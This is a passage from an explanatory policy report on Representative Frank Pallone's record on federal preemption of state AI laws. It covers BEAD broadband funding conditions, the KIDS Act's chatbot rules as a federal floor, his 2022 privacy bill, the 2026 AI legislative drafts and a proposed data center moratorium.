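Pallone's clearest comments on the order are about broadband money. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the part of a state's grant left after it has paid to build networks. A great deal was left because the administration had made states use cheaper technologies. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put the delayed money at about $20 billion, nearly half the programme.

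A draft of the order had leaked in November. On 25 November Pallone, Matsui and Clarke wrote to Arielle Roth, who heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD. They reminded Roth that an executive order "cannot override existing laws passed by Congress", according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Democrats Demand Trump Administration Follow the Law and Implement BEAD Program* (2025). Much of the letter was about other matters, such as whether satellites could replace fibre-optic lines.

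Roth did not reply, and the three wrote again on 10 March 2026, the day before the BEAD conditions were due. In this second letter, published by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026), they said that withholding money because a state had passed laws against AI harms would be "blatantly unlawful and a clear impoundment of appropriated funds". Impoundment is a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has provided. They argued that Congress had listed the permitted uses of the leftover money in the 2021 infrastructure law, and that NTIA could not add its own conditions.

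This argument does not depend on whether state AI laws are any good, so a supporter of preemption could accept it. It would not have worked against Ted Cruz's plan of June 2025, because Congress would have set the condition in that plan. Trump's order applies the ban only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which gives the administration some flexibility. If Pallone is right about the 2021 law, federal law may not allow the ban at all.

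The dispute had produced no clear answer by the autumn. NTIA missed the March deadline, and Roth said it was "taking additional time", ArcaMax reported. In June she promised a subcommittee of Pallone's committee guidance "this summer". A policy notice was out by early September, but Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, reported that states should not expect further guidance soon. At the end of September, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all their money, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

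As of June, the Associated Press had found no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state because of its AI laws. Pallone and his colleagues had warned that the AI condition could tie BEAD up in years of lawsuits. The money was late anyway, even for states that had done nothing to regulate AI.

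## What federal AI law Pallone would accept

Pallone's statements on the moratorium, the defence bill and BEAD leave open whether he would accept a federal AI law that displaces stricter state laws. His work on children's online safety is better evidence of his position. In December 2025 and March 2026 he opposed bills because of their preemption clauses, and in June 2026 he and Guthrie agreed on a bill that sets federal rules for AI chatbots and lets states go further.

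### Objections to a ceiling

On 11 December 2025, the day Trump signed his order, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee took up 18 bills on children's online safety. Pallone complained that several of them "put a ceiling on kids' privacy and safety". He refused to support the current versions of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which covers the design of online platforms, and COPPA 2.0, which updates the federal law on children's data. The bills would have filled part of the gap in federal law that he had criticized in November, but he objected that technology changes quickly and states would be unable to respond to new harms.

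On behalf of businesses, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce took the opposite position in its *KOSA Markup Letter* (2025), welcoming many of the changes to the two bills and asking Congress for "a single national standard".

Pallone also warned that the bills would wipe out state product liability laws and could prevent parents who had lost children from suing. Product liability law lets people sue the maker of a product whose defective design injured them. Much of it comes from state court decisions rather than statutes, but a broad federal clause can still displace it. According to a republished Verge report, *House energy commerce kids online safety package hearing*, the new KOSA barred states from enforcing any law that "relates to" the matters the bill covered. Suppose parents sue a company because its app recommended self-harm videos to their daughter. If the federal act covers recommendation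 systems, the company can argue that the state's rule on defective design relates to those systems and that the judge must dismiss the case. The company would not have to show that the parents' claim conflicts with the act.

By March 2026 Republicans had combined many of the bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act. AAJ (2026), the association of American trial lawyers, saw that version as a further threat to lawsuits. The bill held platforms responsible only if they knew, or wilfully ignored, that a user was a child, while some state laws also cover platforms that should have known. A company could argue that the stricter state test conflicts with the federal one. AAJ was not neutral, since trial lawyers earn fees from these suits, but the two tests did differ.

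At the committee's markup on 5 March, Pallone accused Republicans of "walking away from the stronger preemption standards" in earlier versions. He meant standards that would override less state law, although "strong preemption" normally means overriding more. In his next sentence he complained that the new standards were "inadequate to allow states to pass stronger laws", which he thought mattered especially because AI could change technology so quickly. He also feared for lawsuits against companies such as Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified the month before in a trial about social media addiction.

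Pallone did not say which earlier versions he meant. They cannot have been the December texts of KOSA and COPPA 2.0, since he had said those would "forever close the door" on greater state protection. He may have meant drafts from his talks with Guthrie, which he mentioned in the same statement, or versions of KOSA from before the House rewrote it. Some of the smaller bills may also have left more room for state law in December than in March.

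The committee approved the package 28–24, with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). Guthrie said the lack of agreement could not be "an excuse for inaction".

### A federal floor for chatbots

Guthrie and Pallone announced a deal on 22 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids internet safety bill* (2026) reported, citing a source close to the talks, that the new text would use preemption to set a floor for state laws, in response to Democratic concerns. The law firm Pillsbury found that the revised bill generally overrode state laws only where they conflicted with it, and allowed states to give minors greater protection. The chatbot provisions had their own similar clause.

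Those provisions are the closest Pallone has come to endorsing a federal AI law in detail. They would apply when a company knows, or should know, that a user is a minor. The chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI system and could not falsely claim to be a licensed professional. If the user raised suicide, the company would have to provide information about crisis services. The company would also have to suggest a break after three hours of continuous conversation and adopt reasonable policies on risks such as sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs.

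A state could add to these rules. If it required companies to suggest a break after one hour, a company could comply with both laws by suggesting one after one hour and again after three. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* explains that courts find a conflict when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. In its example, the federal act would probably override a state law that forbade gaming platforms to limit any user's spending. A law giving parents more control than the act requires might survive. The bill also expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, which answers most of Pallone's worry about the courts.

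In *Pallone Floor Remarks in Support of the KIDS Act* (2026), his speech to the House on 29 June, Pallone called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". He said it was meant to let states pass and enforce stronger laws, "including those with a duty of care", and to let lawsuits against chatbot providers and social media companies continue. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Senate's version of KOSA has one, but the House bill states that its platform rules do not create one.

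That omission explains why Pallone was so specific. A company facing a state duty of care could argue that Congress had considered and rejected such a duty, so the state law was an obstacle to the federal plan. The clause allowing greater protection is a good counterargument. Pallone's speech supports that counterargument as evidence of what Congress intended, though judges usually give a statute's words more weight than a member's speech.

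Some Democrats did not trust the wording. In May, New York's attorney general and 44 others had warned that the KIDS Act could limit states' power to enforce stronger protections. Their warning came before the June compromise, but Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York told Politico that their concerns "weighed heavily" on her decision to vote no (*Kids' safety package wins House approval*, 2026). Senators Maria Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal argued before the House vote that the bill could still affect state privacy laws and lawsuits already under way, according to IAPP's *US House passes the KIDS Act*.

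The House passed the bill 267–117 under a procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, in this case 256. It then stalled. *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reported that senators who wanted a duty of care had declared the bill "dead" in their chamber.

Pallone made concessions to reach the agreement. He accepted a bill with no duty of care, and although he had wanted to ban data brokers from selling children's data, he settled for making them register and pay a fee. On state law, he seems to have got nearly everything he asked for in March. He was still defending the agreement on 1 September, when he said in *Pallone Opening Remarks at Subcommittee Markup of 12 Bills* (2026) that another children's bill "directly contradicts" it.

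### The privacy bill of 2022

Pallone's largest technology bill would have overridden some stricter state laws, although the KIDS Act alone would suggest that he accepts federal minimum standards and rejects federal limits on how far states can go. He sponsored the bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (H.R. 8152), in 2022 as chairman of the committee. It would have given consumers throughout the country rights over their personal data and stopped states from enforcing most privacy laws covering the same ground, including stricter ones.

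The bill had a long list of exceptions that would have let states keep general consumer protection and civil rights laws, rules on notifying people of data breaches, and Illinois's law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. The committee approved the bill 53–2 in July 2022, with two California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, voting against it. California officials objected that it would weaken their state's privacy law and prevent the legislature from improving it. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, shared their concerns, and the House never voted on the bill.

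Pallone does not oppose preemption in principle. In 2022 he was willing to override state laws, including some stricter than his own bill, in return for a broad federal law that Republicans would support.

The dispute over the privacy bill resembled the one over AI. California had legislated first, companies complained of a patchwork of state laws, and the bill would have made large companies assess whether certain algorithms could harm people, for example by discriminating against them. But the 2025 moratorium offered consumers no new rights, so Pallone could consistently sponsor the privacy bill and oppose the moratorium.

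His December 2025 objection is harder to reconcile with the 2022 privacy bill. If states must be free to act because technology changes fast, they needed that freedom in 2022 too. Perhaps Pallone has changed his mind since then, as AI has developed and more states have passed their own privacy laws. Or he may still accept a federal law that bars states from going further, provided it is strong enough, and have thought the children's bills too weak to justify that restriction. In the December statement he repeated that a comprehensive federal privacy law would best protect both children and adults, but he did not say whether it should override state law.

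### The AI proposals of 2026

The White House published its framework for AI legislation on 20 March 2026. Trump's December order had told his advisers to exempt state child safety laws from preemption. By the end of June, the White House was trying to get Congress behind a bill to preempt some state AI laws, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier, was working with the administration on a children's safety package that could include such preemption. Guthrie and Pallone had left preemption of state AI laws out of their own children's safety package.

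An exemption for child safety would address only part of Pallone's objection, because in June 2025 he also defended state laws unrelated to children, such as those on election deepfakes.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a more detailed proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let them keep enforcing laws on how people use or deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the affected laws included a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would also have "federalized" California, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of the most advanced models.

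Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced the state rules with federal ones. Developers with revenue of more than $500 million a year would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. A developer that broke the safety requirements could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

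In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said that fifty different state laws would leave American companies behind China while doing little for consumers. Trahan said the draft would address the dangers of AI "without smothering American innovation". The distinction between development and use strengthens their case, because a state's rules on training are the most likely to affect customers in other states.

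But the distinction is hard to apply. A state law requiring developers to test whether a model encourages suicide before they release it would regulate development. A law requiring companies to block such conversations with minors would seem to regulate use, but some companies might have to retrain the model to comply, and could argue that the law regulated development. Critics told Roll Call that the clause would reach further in practice than its sponsors claimed. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling".

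House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the same day. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that they did not support it "as it currently stands". They did not mention preemption, so they may have objected to the weakness of the federal rules, the loss of state rules, or both.

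Pallone and Zoe Lofgren are ex officio co-chairs of this commission because each is the ranking member of a relevant committee, according to Briefly's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*. But only Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer issued the statement, and Lieu said a few days later that the commission "only speaks for itself", as Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported. There is no known statement by Pallone himself on the draft.

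His record does not show what he thought of the draft either. The draft would have set a ceiling on rules for AI development, and he had criticised ceilings in the children's bills. But its preemption was narrower than that in his 2022 privacy bill and would have expired after three years. The laws he has most often defended, on disclosure, deepfakes and chatbots, mostly concern the use of AI, and according to its text, the draft would have left such laws alone.

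### The data center moratorium

In *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026), three weeks after the draft appeared, Pallone called for a moratorium on building AI data centers until Congress could ensure that they did not harm "our nation's air, water, and power bills". Unlike the 2025 moratorium, this one would not affect state rules on chatbots, deepfakes or AI models.

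He soon softened the proposal. On 20 July he said in *Pallone Opening Remarks at Full Committee Markup* (2026) that "we may need a moratorium" if Congress did not set sufficient limits. Later that month he told Siegel that he would first seek federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs. Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on his committee, did not support a moratorium, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not endorsed one.

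Pallone defends states' freedom to be stricter than Congress but has shown little interest in their freedom to be more lenient, as the proposal illustrates. He praised four towns in his district for seeking data center moratoriums and wanted Congress to "follow in their footsteps", much as he had called states laboratories for AI rules. But a national halt would also bind states that want data centers for the jobs and tax revenue, and a federal floor would similarly bind a state that prefers lighter regulation.

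### After the election

Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 54 Senate seats in November 2026, by K&L Gates' count of the races called by 10 November. They will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), and will have a majority on Energy and Commerce. Pallone is the committee's senior Democrat and so the natural candidate for chairman. His colleagues chose him unanimously in December 2020 (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Pallone Elected Chairman of Energy and Commerce Committee*, 2020), but as of early December 2026, no report showed that they had done so again. He has made no known statement on AI law since the election.

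As chairman, he could keep a moratorium on state AI laws off the committee's agenda, which he could not do in 2025. Passing a law of his own would be harder. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them, so Republicans can ask for preemption in exchange for their support, as they could in 2022. The KIDS Act shows that some House Republicans will accept a floor on children's safety, but that bill left wider preemption of state AI laws for later.

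Pallone will also have competition within his party. Lieu promised that the commission would give Jeffries a framework for AI legislation by the end of 2026, and on 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest leadership post, according to Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026). Pallone and Lieu agreed about the KIDS Act, which Lieu called "a good first step" because it made federal preemption a floor.

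By December that approach had spread to bills on the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. None of them would preempt stronger state laws, which the article called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Only six months earlier, Trahan had proposed a three-year ban on state laws on AI development. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

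Pallone has taken no known position on the three December bills. They meet the standard he applied to the KIDS Act because they would let states go further than Congress, but another of his objections may apply. On 1 September he refused to support Republican bills on American competitiveness in AI and quantum technology, partly because they gave "open-ended authority" to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Each of the December bills would put a new AI regulator in Lutnick's department and let the government block models it considered dangerous.
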